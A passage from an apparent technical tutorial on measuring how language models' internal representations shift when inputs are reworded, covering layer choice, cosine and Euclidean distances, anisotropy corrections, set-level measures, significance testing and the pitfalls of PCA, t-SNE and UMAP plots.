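The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of token position. Acevedo and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-V3, the similarity between the representations of paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. They measured similarity by checking whether sentences had the same near neighbours as their paraphrases, on a scale where randomly paired sentences score 0 and perfect matches score 1.

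Scores for sentences that share only their grammar followed a different pattern. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same sequence of word types but unrelated meanings. Pairs like this scored above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined the token vectors, and above 0.4 when they averaged them. The central layers therefore represent paraphrases similarly while still keeping information about the form of the sentence. Acevedo and colleagues found the same general patterns in two much smaller models.

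Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models. For each model, they calculated the distances between all pairs of sentences in a set, then measured how well the distances in one model matched those in another. A score of 1 would mean that both models rank the pairs in the same order. When both models received the 750 original sentences, the average score was 0.47. It fell only to 0.44 when one model received paraphrases instead, but to 0.22 when one received scrambled sentences.

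Those figures come from averaged vectors at the next-to-last layer. In the first layer the order was reversed, and scrambled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did and nearly as well as intact ones did. Paraphrases overtook scrambled sentences within the early layers. This makes sense because first-layer vectors still depend heavily on individual words, and scrambling a sentence keeps its words while paraphrasing replaces some of them. A researcher who read only one of these two layers could conclude that the models encode words and not meaning, or the reverse, depending on the layer.

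The study compares models with each other, so it doesn't measure how far one model's vector moves when a sentence is reworded. It also doesn't show that late layers capture every aspect of meaning. Swapping "The president advised the doctor" for "The doctor advised the president" hardly affected the match between models, perhaps partly because the vectors were averages. But changes to negation reduced the match from 0.43 to 0.18, and their effect grew through the middle layers.

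Rizwan and colleagues found that representations keep traces of an input's exact wording in every layer. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, later layers more often placed paraphrases closer to each other than to distractors that shared their words, but errors occurred at every layer. Even models trained to measure similarity did poorly when a distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or the relation between two things.

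They also trained probes to identify the input token from the vector at its position. The probes did very well in the earliest layers, worst around the middle, and somewhat better later, before declining near the output. So information about the exact words does not decline steadily through the network. Averaged vectors also became worse at telling paraphrases from distractors in the same middle region, at about 40–60% of the network's depth.

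This seems to contradict Acevedo and colleagues, who found paraphrases most similar in the central layers. However, the two studies used different models and different comparisons. Acevedo and colleagues used random pairs, like the Alaska question and the unrelated one about plants, while Rizwan and colleagues used distractors like the Louisiana question, which differs from the original by one name. Both results can hold if the middle layers bring paraphrases closer together but leave sentences with shared words closer still.

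### Sweeping, choosing and reporting

Since no single reading is right for every model and task, researchers can treat the choice as part of the experiment:

1. List the layers and positions to test before looking at any distances. For typos, include the edited token and several positions after it.
2. At each one, measure the reworded pairs, the unrelated pairs and the pairs with changed meanings.
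3. Choose a reading on one set of questions and apply it unchanged to another, keeping all versions of a question in the same set.
4. Report the results for every layer and position, and mark the one chosen.

Separate data are important because the best reading in a sweep may be best partly by chance. Three positions in a 32-layer model make 96 readings, and the best of them will usually look better than it would on new questions. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, used a suitable design for a related task, finding a direction in the vectors that separates correct from incorrect programs. They fitted the direction on one group of programming tasks, chose the layer on a second and measured accuracy on a third. They also reported the accuracy of whichever layer did best on the third group, as an upper limit.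 The gap between the two accuracies shows how much of the apparent performance depends on knowing the best layer in advance.

Their study also gives a reason to repeat the choice for each new task. They tested 576 combinations of method, prompt, position, data and model, and the best position changed from one benchmark to the other. The best layer can also depend on the token position. Wang and colleagues found that prompt tokens gave the best results at intermediate layers, while generated tokens did well at late ones, so a layer chosen using one kind of token could give a poor reading with the other.

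It is better to choose the layer and token that best separate rewordings from changes of meaning than those that give the smallest distance between rewordings. The smallest distance favours layers where all inputs are close together. Even with the better rule, the difference between neighbouring layers may be too small to matter. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, the scores formed a broad plateau in the upper-middle layers, and the reported uncertainty intervals were too wide to distinguish layer 23 alone from layers 23 and 24 together. Such results would not support a claim that layer 23 is special.

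Results from other models can suggest which layers to test first. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) places the best layer for extracting answers at 56–70% of the network's depth in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It also describes a pattern in a Llama model that appeared at layer 12 but not at layers 11 or 13, so testing only every fifth layer could miss a similar pattern.

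Comparing distances across layers and token choices shows where a claim of stability applies. If rewordings are closer to the original than changes of meaning are at every late layer, the conclusion doesn't depend on which late layer the researcher chose. If that order reverses between layers, or between the last token and the average over tokens, the researcher should specify the layers and token choices at which the representation is stable instead of calling the whole model stable.

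## Measuring the distance and giving it a scale

After choosing a layer and token, the researcher measures the distance between the vector for the original input and the vector for its reworded copy. The choice among common distance formulas can change which of two models appears to have the larger shift in its representations. With any formula, the distance is hard to interpret until the researcher compares it with the distance between unrelated inputs.

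### Distance, cosine and angle

Write $h$ for the original's representation and $h'$ for the reworded input's, each a list of $d$ numbers. The Euclidean distance is the length of the displacement:

$$\|h'-h\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(h'_i-h_i)^2}$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two vectors:

$$\cos(h,h') = \frac{\sum_{i} h_i h'_i}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The angle $\theta$ between them is the arccosine of this number, and the cosine distance is $1-\cos\theta$.

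If both vectors have length $R$, the Euclidean distance between their tips is the chord

$$\|h'-h\| = 2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

With $R=1$, a rotation of 10° gives a chord of 0.17 and a rotation of 30° gives 0.52, about three times as much. The cosines are 0.985 and 0.866, which make the threefold difference hard to see. That difference matters because the chord limits how much a linear probe's score can change, so David and colleagues reported their typo rotations in degrees.

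Cosine distance errs in the other direction. For the same two rotations it is 0.015 and 0.134, a ninefold difference. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, proves that the cosine distance between vectors of length 1 is half their squared Euclidean distance. The two measures therefore rank any set of pairs identically, but their averages can give different answers about which model is more stable. Suppose that rewording turns two questions' vectors by 20° each in model A, and by 0° and 35° in model B. The average Euclidean distance is larger in A (0.35 against 0.30), while the average cosine distance is larger in B (0.090 against 0.060).

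A rewording may also change a vector's length. Unlike cosine distance, Euclidean distance includes that change, so checking the lengths before choosing a measure is useful.

### Dividing by a baseline

Raw distances aren't comparable between models because each model has its own scale. Multiplying one layer's outputs by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's final output unchanged, but makes every distance at that layer ten times as large.

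Suppose a paraphrase moves the vector by 3 in one model, where unrelated inputs typically lie 30 apart, and by 0.5 in another, where they typically lie 1 apart. The paraphrase covers a tenth of the usual distance in the first model and half of it in the second, so the second model is less stable, even though its vector moved only a sixth as far.

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, turn this comparison into a formula. For $n$ original inputs, the normalised displacement is

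$$d_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|h'_i-h_i\|}{\operatorname{median}_{i\neq j}\|h_i-h_j\|}$$

The measure is the ratio of the average shift to the baseline distance. The baseline was about 31 in one network for recognising handwritten digits and 23 in another, so the same raw shift would give a ratio about a third larger in the second.

The normalised displacement depends on which inputs supply the baseline. Questions about American history probably lie closer together than questions about history, chemistry and cooking, so a study that uses only American history questions will report larger normalised displacements for the same shifts. Values from two studies are comparable only if their baselines come from similar collections of inputs.

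### Nearest neighbours and the worst rewording

Another way to avoid the problem of scale is to count neighbours. For each reworded input, Ismalej and colleagues find the $k$ nearest original vectors and check whether its own original is among them. The recovery rate is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,i\in\mathcal{N}_k(h'_i)\,\right]$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k(h'_i)$ is the set of those $k$ neighbours, and the bracket counts 1 if the original is in it and 0 otherwise. Multiplying all distances by ten leaves the rate unchanged. Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, use neighbour ranks to compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions, and note the cost, which is that ranks discard the absolute distances. A recovery rate of 100% can't distinguish a tiny shift from one that nearly reaches the next question.

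The rate also depends on the pool of originals. Guessing gives $k/n$ for a pool of $n$ questions, so with $k=10$, a rate of 60% is far above the 1% expected by chance among 1,000 questions but only slightly above the 50% expected among 20. The test is easy when the questions in the pool are unrelated, and much harder when the pool includes near-copies with different meanings, such as the Louisiana version of the Alaska question.

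Averages can hide a single rewording that moves the vector a long way. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, therefore measure the worst case over a set of altered versions of one image, with the original included. For vectors of length 1, two of their measures are

$$R_{\cos} = \frac{1-\min_{a,b}\cos(h_a,h_b)}{2}, \qquad R_{\text{euc}} = \frac{\max_{a,b}\|h_a-h_b\|}{2}$$

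where $a$ and $b$ range over all the versions. The second is the square root of the first, so reporting both adds nothing. Their third measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains every version's vector. It also reflects how the versions spread in more than one direction. Three unit vectors spaced 120° apart in a plane have $R_{\cos}=0.75$ but a radius of 1, the largest possible.

A worst-case distance can't shrink as rewordings are added, so comparisons need the same number of rewordings for every question and model. When Liu and colleagues varied the strength of image compression, the radius levelled off after about 20 randomly chosen settings, or 5 evenly spaced ones. Paraphrases don't vary along a single scale as compression strength does, so 20 is the better guide for them, though even that may be too low.

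### Vectors that share a direction

Cosine needs a baseline even more than Euclidean distance does, because the representations of unrelated inputs often have a cosine close to 1. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding a shared component (0, 0, 3) to both gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). Their dot product is 9 and each has length $\sqrt{10}$, so their cosine is 0.9. The Euclidean distance is still $\sqrt{2}$, because the shared component cancels in the subtraction.

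Researchers call this crowding around a common direction anisotropy. The warning about it in language models goes back to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019). Ethayarajh averaged the cosine between randomly chosen words in three early models. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Suppose that the same word in different sentences has an average cosine of 0.95. This would mean that context hardly affects the word's vector if random words averaged 0, but that context affects it a lot if they averaged 0.99, since two uses of one word would then be less alike than two random words. Ethayarajh therefore measured the random average at every layer and subtracted it from the same-word average.

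The problem persists in later models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found random-pair averages between 0.86 and 0.99 in 21 models, at the layers where the models' languages overlapped most. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models. Its correction divides by $1-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the model's random-pair average. Combined with subtraction, this gives

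$$s = \frac{\cos(h,h')-\mu}{1-\mu}$$

Subtracting $\mu$, the typical cosine between unrelated inputs, gives two identical vectors a score of 0.7 in a model with $\mu=0.3$ but only 0.1 in one with $\mu=0.9$. Dividing the result by $1-\mu$ makes both scores 1. A paraphrase with a cosine of 0.98 to its original then scores 0.8 if $\mu$ is 0.90. If $\mu$ is 0.99, it scores −1, because it is further from its original than unrelated inputs usually are from each other.

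*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) shows the geometry behind these numbers. The paper averages each vocabulary token's vectors across different contexts, then finds the centre of these averages. The centre's distance from the origin grows with depth, from 35 to 379 in GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 in Gemma-2. In GPT-2, the distance between a typical token's average and the centre is about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer. If the tokens' offsets from the centre were at right angles to the centre's vector and to one another, the cosine between two tokens' averages would be about 0.61 for the first ratio and 0.92 for the second. The first cosine is close to what Ethayarajh measured for individual words in the middle layers.

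The amount of crowding can also depend on which vectors are taken from the model. Mamba is a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), its final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999, but averages over tokens did not have this problem. A cosine of 0.9999 corresponds to an angle of about 0.8°, compared with about 8° for 0.99, so cosines that look nearly equal can reflect very different amounts of crowding.

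Some papers report a different diagnostic. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) adds the ratio of the average vector's length to the vectors' average length:

$$\mathrm{MNR} = \frac{\left\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} h_i\right\|}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\|h_i\|}$$

For a large set of equally long vectors, this ratio is the square root of the average cosine between random pairs. A ratio of 0.95 therefore corresponds to the same degree of crowding as a cosine of 0.90.

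### A few dimensions that dominate

A high random-pair cosine shows that vectors share an offset, but not how they vary around it. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore also uses IsoScore, which reaches 1 when variance is spread evenly over all dimensions and falls as it concentrates in a few. A constant offset raises cosines without changing Euclidean distances. A dimension with very large variance is worse, because it can determine which pairs look close by either cosine or Euclidean distance.

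Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to individual dimensions. Cosine is a sum over dimensions, and dimension $i$ contributes $h_i h'_i/(\|h\|\,\|h'\|)$. In two late layers of XLNet, a language model with 768 dimensions, one dimension supplied at least 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. Removing the top contributor from BERT's layer 11 changed the similarities so much that the new values explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

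These dimensions mattered much less to the models' outputs. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted word probabilities hardly changed. In BERT, the gap between the dimensions' effect on distance and their effect on output was smaller. Many of the dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in the text. A paraphrase that adds or drops a full stop could therefore produce a large distance that has little to do with the model's answer. Researchers who average over tokens should also check how much the first token affects the result.

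Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets with reference labels. The study found that the share of total variance in a model's most variable dimension predicted when cosine would measure meaning poorly. In GPT-2, one dimension held 41% of the variance, and pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. In the nine models where this share exceeded 1%, comparing the rank order of each vector's numbers improved rank correlation with the labels by 0.053 over cosine. In the other ten, even the best alternative improved it by only about 0.001.

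Theory also gives a reason to distrust the scale of individual dimensions. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple linear models that recommend items by multiplying a user vector by an item vector. Tripling one dimension of every item vector and dividing the same dimension of every user vector by three leaves the recommendations unchanged but changes the cosines between items. For example, the item vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but tripling their first dimension gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. One common training objective does not fix this scale, so the cosines are arbitrary, while another has a unique solution.

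The proof covers only linear models, although Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep ones. Bouhsine replies that the ambiguity disappears if training keeps the vectors at length 1, as it does for many models built to compare texts. Rescaling the vectors after training doesn't help, because they already contain the arbitrary proportions. Training doesn't keep the internal representations of ordinary language models at length 1, so the reply doesn't resolve the ambiguity for them. Training for cosine also doesn't guarantee that variance is spread evenly. In Parupudi's study, E5-Mistral still concentrated its variance despite such training, while multilingual BERT spread it well without any. Measuring the spread is therefore safer than inferring it from the training method.

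### Correcting the vectors

The usual remedies transform all the vectors before measuring anything.

| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtracts the average vector | Leaves high-variance dimensions in place |
| Standardising | Centres, then divides each dimension by its standard deviation | Enlarges dimensions that barely vary |
| Whitening | Centres, then gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations | Needs many inputs and can enlarge noise |
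| Dropping directions | Centres, then removes the few directions with the most variance | May remove useful information |
| Ranking | Replaces each number by its rank within the vector | Discards the sizes of differences |

Centring removes the shared component in the example above, so with a large sample the cosine returns to about 0. Centring does not change Euclidean distances, because subtracting the same vector from both representations leaves their difference the same.

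Whitening replaces $h$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is now the average vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. With 500 questions and 4,096 dimensions, most directions have no variance to rescale, so there is no unique way to whiten the vectors. The researcher needs more inputs, fewer dimensions or an adjusted estimate of $\Sigma$.

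Timkey and van Schijndel compared all of these remedies except whitening by how well the resulting similarities matched people's ratings of word pairs. Standardising did best, improving the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring helped in most cases but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still controlled the variation. Dropping directions generally worked, though it was sensitive to the number dropped. Ranking helped in every layer of every model, but often by less.

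Parupudi's results suggest checking how concentrated a model's variance is before removing any directions. In the nine models with concentrated variance, removing the top ten directions raised cosine's average correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417. In the ten models with well-spread variance, it lowered the correlation by 0.014. Removing ten random directions had little effect, so the improvement came from removing those particular directions, not from having fewer dimensions.

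Keeping only the directions with the most variance is riskier still, because a researcher could miss a complete change of language. Holmström and colleagues found layers where two directions held 98% of the variance. Probes that used only those high-variance directions identified a text's language no better than chance, while probes that used the remaining directions were right 96–99% of the time.

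Whatever the remedy, researchers should estimate the averages and variances from separate inputs and apply the same transformation to originals and rewordings. Centring the two groups separately erases any shift that all the rewordings share, such as the effect of putting every question in capitals. Researchers should also report the uncorrected results, because these comparisons measured only how well each remedy agreed with human judgements of meaning, and a dimension that reduces that agreement may still affect the model's answers.

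### Matched pairs and whole sets

Normalised displacement, recovery and worst-case distance depend on knowing which original each rewording came from. Other measures compare the whole set of original vectors with the whole set of reworded ones.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each set to the average similarity between them. With $k(u,v)=\exp(-\gamma\|u-v\|^2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance,

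$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left[k(h_i,h_j)+k(h'_i,h'_j)-2k(h_i,h'_j)\right]$$

The Fréchet distance summarises each set by its average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, as though it followed a bell curve in many dimensions:

$$F = \|\mu-\mu'\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\right)$$

Here "tr" is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In this form $F$ is a squared distance.

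Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether inputs that are close together in one set are also close together in the other. Put the original vectors in the rows of a matrix $H$ and the reworded ones in the same order in $H'$, then subtract each matrix's average row. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|H'^{\top}H\|_F^2}{\|H^{\top}H\|_F\,\|H'^{\top}H'\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets have the same shape, apart from rotation, reflection, position and overall size.

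A set of questions can keep its shape even when rewording moves every question in it. For example, four original questions might lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The table compares three ways rewording might move them.

| Measure | Each copy moves to the next corner clockwise | Every copy moves 10 to the right | The copies form a square twice as wide, with the same centre |
|---|---|---|---|
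| Normalised displacement | 1 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Recovery with $k=1$ | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| MMD | 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Fréchet distance, squared | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| CKA | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, every rewording sits exactly where a different question was, so the representation is about as unstable as it can be. MMD and the Fréchet distance are still zero because the same four points are occupied, and CKA is 1 because the square has only rotated. Unlike the other two set measures, CKA depends on the order of the rows. If only two neighbouring corners swap places, it falls to 0.5, while MMD and the Fréchet distance stay at zero.

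Srivastava, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound*, use an example with five points to make the same argument about the Fréchet distance, and recommend using it alongside measures based on pairs. The squared Fréchet distance cannot exceed the average squared displacement, so a large distance proves that pairs have moved, but a small one doesn't show that they stayed in place.

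CKA also responds weakly to small shifts. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, prove that it falls below 1 in proportion to the square of the shift, so a shift one tenth as large has roughly a hundredth of the effect. CKA can also fail to distinguish models. Across the 21 models that Holmström and colleagues studied, CKA between languages ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73 and barely correlated with how well skills learned in English carried over to other languages. A measure based on nearest neighbours had a correlation of 0.90. They suggest that the vectors' shared direction inflates CKA. A few high-variance directions could do this, but a constant offset can't, because CKA subtracts the averages.

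Set measures are useful when there are no matched pairs, or when a researcher wants to know whether rewording shifts a whole collection of inputs. CKA can also compare models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Pair measures should come first when the question is whether a reworded input stays near its own original.

### Testing significance when rewordings share an original

Testing whether the average displacement differs from zero is pointless, since almost any edit moves the vector a little. Useful tests compare displacements, for example between paraphrases and edits that change the meaning, or between two models.

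Suppose 100 questions have eight paraphrases each, which gives 800 distances. These distances are not independent, because if an original has an unusual vector, all eight of its distances will tend to be unusual. If distances that share an original have a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 800 is about as precise as the average of $800/(1+7\times0.5)\approx178$ independent distances. A standard test that treats the 800 as independent will produce p-values that are too small.

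The simplest solution is to reduce each original to one number:

1. For each question, average the distances from the original to its paraphrases.
2. Do the same for its meaning-changing edits, and subtract the first average from the second.
3. Flip the signs of the 100 differences at random, many times, and recalculate their average each time.
4. Report how often the random average is at least as large as the real one.

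If paraphrases and changes of meaning moved the vectors equally, a positive difference would be as likely as a negative one of the same size, so flipping the signs is a fair comparison. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does much the same with the ranks of the differences. The number of originals limits how strong the evidence can be. With nine originals, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is $1/2^9$, or about 0.002, however many paraphrases each one has. Parupudi tested whether removing the top directions improved cosine in the nine models with concentrated variance, and got this minimum p-value because all nine improved.

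Researchers can estimate an interval around a normalised displacement with a bootstrap that resamples whole questions. They draw 100 questions at random with replacement, keep all the paraphrases of each, recalculate both the average shift and the baseline, and repeat perhaps 1,000 times. The baseline should leave out pairs of a question with itself, since their distance is zero.

Permutation tests for set measures also need to account for the pairing. Ismalej and colleagues tested MMD by pooling the original and perturbed vectors and shuffling them freely. But each perturbed vector usually lies near its own original, so the two sets resemble each other more than two independent samples would, and free shuffling can miss a small shift that all the pairs share. Randomly swapping the labels "original" and "perturbed" within each pair avoids this. With eight rewordings per question, the equivalent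 is to randomly choose, for each question, which of the nine versions counts as the original.

The same reasoning applies when the observations are models, because models from one family share an architecture and much of their training. Holmström and colleagues' second measure, based on individual dimensions, correlated at 0.84 with performance across languages. When they shuffled the performance scores only within families, the p-value was 0.40, so the evidence for that correlation came mainly from differences between families. The nearest-neighbour measure passed the same test with a p-value of 0.014.

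Testing every layer makes a false alarm more likely. With no real difference at any of 32 layers, we would still expect one or two p-values below 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Holmström and colleagues used for their 20 correlations with individual tasks, limits the expected share of false findings among those a study reports. Researchers can also avoid the problem by using a separate set of questions to choose one layer, then testing only that layer.

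## Plotting originals and rewordings, and reading the plot

Many papers show these distances by reducing each vector, which may contain thousands of numbers, to two coordinates and plotting originals and rewordings together. If the rewordings appear close to their originals, the representation looks stable. But this reduction always loses information, and the three usual methods, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, lose different information.

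### What PCA keeps

Principal component analysis (PCA) works in four steps:

1. Subtract the average vector from every vector.
2. Find the direction along which the vectors vary most.
3. Among the directions at right angles to the first, find the one along which they vary most.
4. Plot each vector's position along these two directions.

If the two directions are the columns of a matrix $V$ and $\mu$ is the average vector, the plotted position of $h$ is $z = V^{\top}(h-\mu)$. The average cancels when we subtract an original's position from its copy's, so

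$$z'-z = V^{\top}(h'-h), \qquad \|z'-z\| \le \|h'-h\|$$

Two points are therefore at least as far apart in the full space as they are in a PCA plot. Points that coincide in the plot may still be far apart in a direction it leaves out.

A two-dimensional plot of text representations usually leaves out much of the variance. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers. The first two principal components accounted for 6.6% of the variance.

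This loss can make rewordings look more stable than they are. Suppose unrelated questions are typically 10 apart in a space like the Wikipedia one. The plot scales distances by roughly the square root of the fraction of variance it keeps, so unrelated questions will be about $10\sqrt{0.066}\approx2.6$ apart in it. Suppose rewording also moves each vector by 10, but in a random direction. A plane captures on average only 2/768 of the squared length of such a move, so the plotted distance will be about $10\sqrt{2/768}\approx0.5$. The rewordings will look five times closer to their originals than unrelated questions are to each other, although the distances are equal in the full space.

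Real displacements aren't random, so the size of this bias varies. But PCA picks the directions in which the originals differ most, and rewording may move vectors in other directions. Researchers can check for this by calculating the share of the displacements' squared length that the plot shows and comparing it with the share for unrelated pairs. In the example, the shares are 0.3% for rewordings and 6.6% for unrelated pairs. A second PCA, fitted to the displacements, shows the plane in which rewording moves the vectors most.

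### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

The other two methods try to keep neighbours together instead of reproducing distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps of t-SNE, which is short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. It first converts the distances from each input $i$ into probabilities that add up to 1, with near inputs getting most of the total:

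$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\|h_j-h_i\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\|h_k-h_i\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The algorithm adjusts the width $\sigma_i$ for each input until all inputs have roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses. This setting is called perplexity. It shares its name with the measure of unfamiliar wording, but here it only controls the size of the neighbourhood. Then t-SNE averages $P_{j|i}$ and $P_{i|j}$ and divides by the number of inputs, giving one value $P_{ij}$ for each pair.

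It then places a point $y_i$ in the plane for each input and calculates a similar set of values from the plotted distances:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

Finally, it moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch $\sum P_{ij}\log(P_{ij}/Q_{ij})$. Separating two close neighbours adds a lot to this sum because their $P_{ij}$ is large, while errors in the distance between two remote groups add little. Different starting positions can also lead to different layouts.

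UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each input to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points as if linked points attracted each other and all points repelled each other. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP's attraction is stronger than t-SNE's, which gives tighter clusters. They warn that with both methods, the distance between two clusters in the plot doesn't indicate how far apart they are in the full space.

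They also compared methods on four datasets. t-SNE plots preserved more of each point's ten nearest neighbours than the other plots did. Plotted distances agreed best with those in the full-dimensional space under PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to reproduce every distance. For the Wikipedia paragraphs, PCA gave a fuzzy cloud, while t-SNE and UMAP showed recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics. So t-SNE and UMAP are useful for discovering groups, but testing robustness also requires knowing how far apart the points are.

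### One plot, very different distances

A t-SNE plot can look the same whether rewording moves the vectors a little or almost as far as changing the question does. Take a set of questions with several wordings each. Suppose that any two wordings of the same question are 1 apart, and any two wordings of different questions are 3 apart. Rewording then moves a vector by a third of the baseline distance. Now add 100 to every squared distance:

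| | Original distances | After adding 100 to each squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Between wordings of one question | 1 | 10.05 |
| Between different questions | 3 | 10.44 |
| First distance as a share of the second | 33% | 96% |
| Possible t-SNE plots | The same set | The same set |

Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator of $P_{j|i}$, and each term of its denominator, by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. The factor cancels, so the probabilities t-SNE uses stay the same. Points with the new distances always exist if the space has enough dimensions.

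Bergam and colleagues use this to prove that any clustered dataset has an "impostor" with exactly the same t-SNE solutions at every perplexity setting but a lower silhouette score. This score compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means wide separation and 0 means none. The impostor's score can be as small a fraction of the original's as we like. In the example, it falls from 0.67 to 0.04.

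They also built an impostor from real measurements of 2,638 cells. They shrank the squared distances to tiny values, added 1 to each, and used multidimensional scaling to find points with the resulting distances. The t-SNE plots of the original and the impostor were hard to tell apart, although the impostor's clusters were barely separated in the data. UMAP isn't exactly invariant to the added constant, but it also showed much the same clusters for both datasets, in different positions.

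Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact equivalence. But in Bergam and colleagues' tests, datasets with very different separation still gave similar plots after this step.

The impostor keeps the order of every point's neighbours, so a plot with copies beside their originals is more like a recovery rate than a normalised displacement. It suggests that each copy's nearest neighbour is its own original, but doesn't show whether the nearest different question is three times as far away or only 4% further.

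The same property makes t-SNE unstable when all distances are nearly equal, which is common in spaces with many dimensions. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points whose squared distances differed by no more than about 1% and produced very different plots by adjusting those small differences. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE displays compact, well-separated clusters when the vectors form them, but a clustered plot does not establish that the vectors are well separated.

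### Hidden outliers and accidents of a single run

One of the most important things to find is a rewording that moves an input's vector exceptionally far, but t-SNE and UMAP show this poorly. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large t-SNE plot, the gap between one point and all the others can't be much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest, however remote the input really is. In their experiments, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. UMAP tended to put remote points deep inside clusters, while PCA usually kept them apart.

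Adding points to a plot can also rearrange the ones already there. Bergam and colleagues made t-SNE plots from vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. The topic clusters remained when they added 1,100 remote outliers, but adding 220 points between groups of articles halved the plot's silhouette score. Meaning-changing edits and scrambled questions may also fall between the originals, so adding them to a robustness plot can change how stable the originals and rewordings look.

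Some patterns in a plot depend on the particular run. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, plotted the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of GPT-2 and LLaMA layers. In three of the six UMAP runs they show for LLaMA, a few remote points squeezed the rest into a smaller area, in one case severely. The main pattern, a separation between attention and feed-forward outputs, appeared in all six.

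They also looked up some of the remote points. Two that nearly overlapped in the plot had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08, an angle of roughly 85°. One came from the full stop after a recipe's title and the other from a vertical bar used in formatting. Points that overlap in the plot can therefore represent almost unrelated vectors.

### A case from 2023: familiar and new instructions

An early study of reworded instructions shows both the appeal and the limits of such a plot. Sun and colleagues tested whether Flan-T5, a model trained to follow written instructions, would do as well with new instructions as with those from its training. The model is now mainly of historical interest, since its largest version has only 11 billion parameters. Graduate students wrote the new instructions for two benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and BIG-bench Lite (a mixture of tasks).

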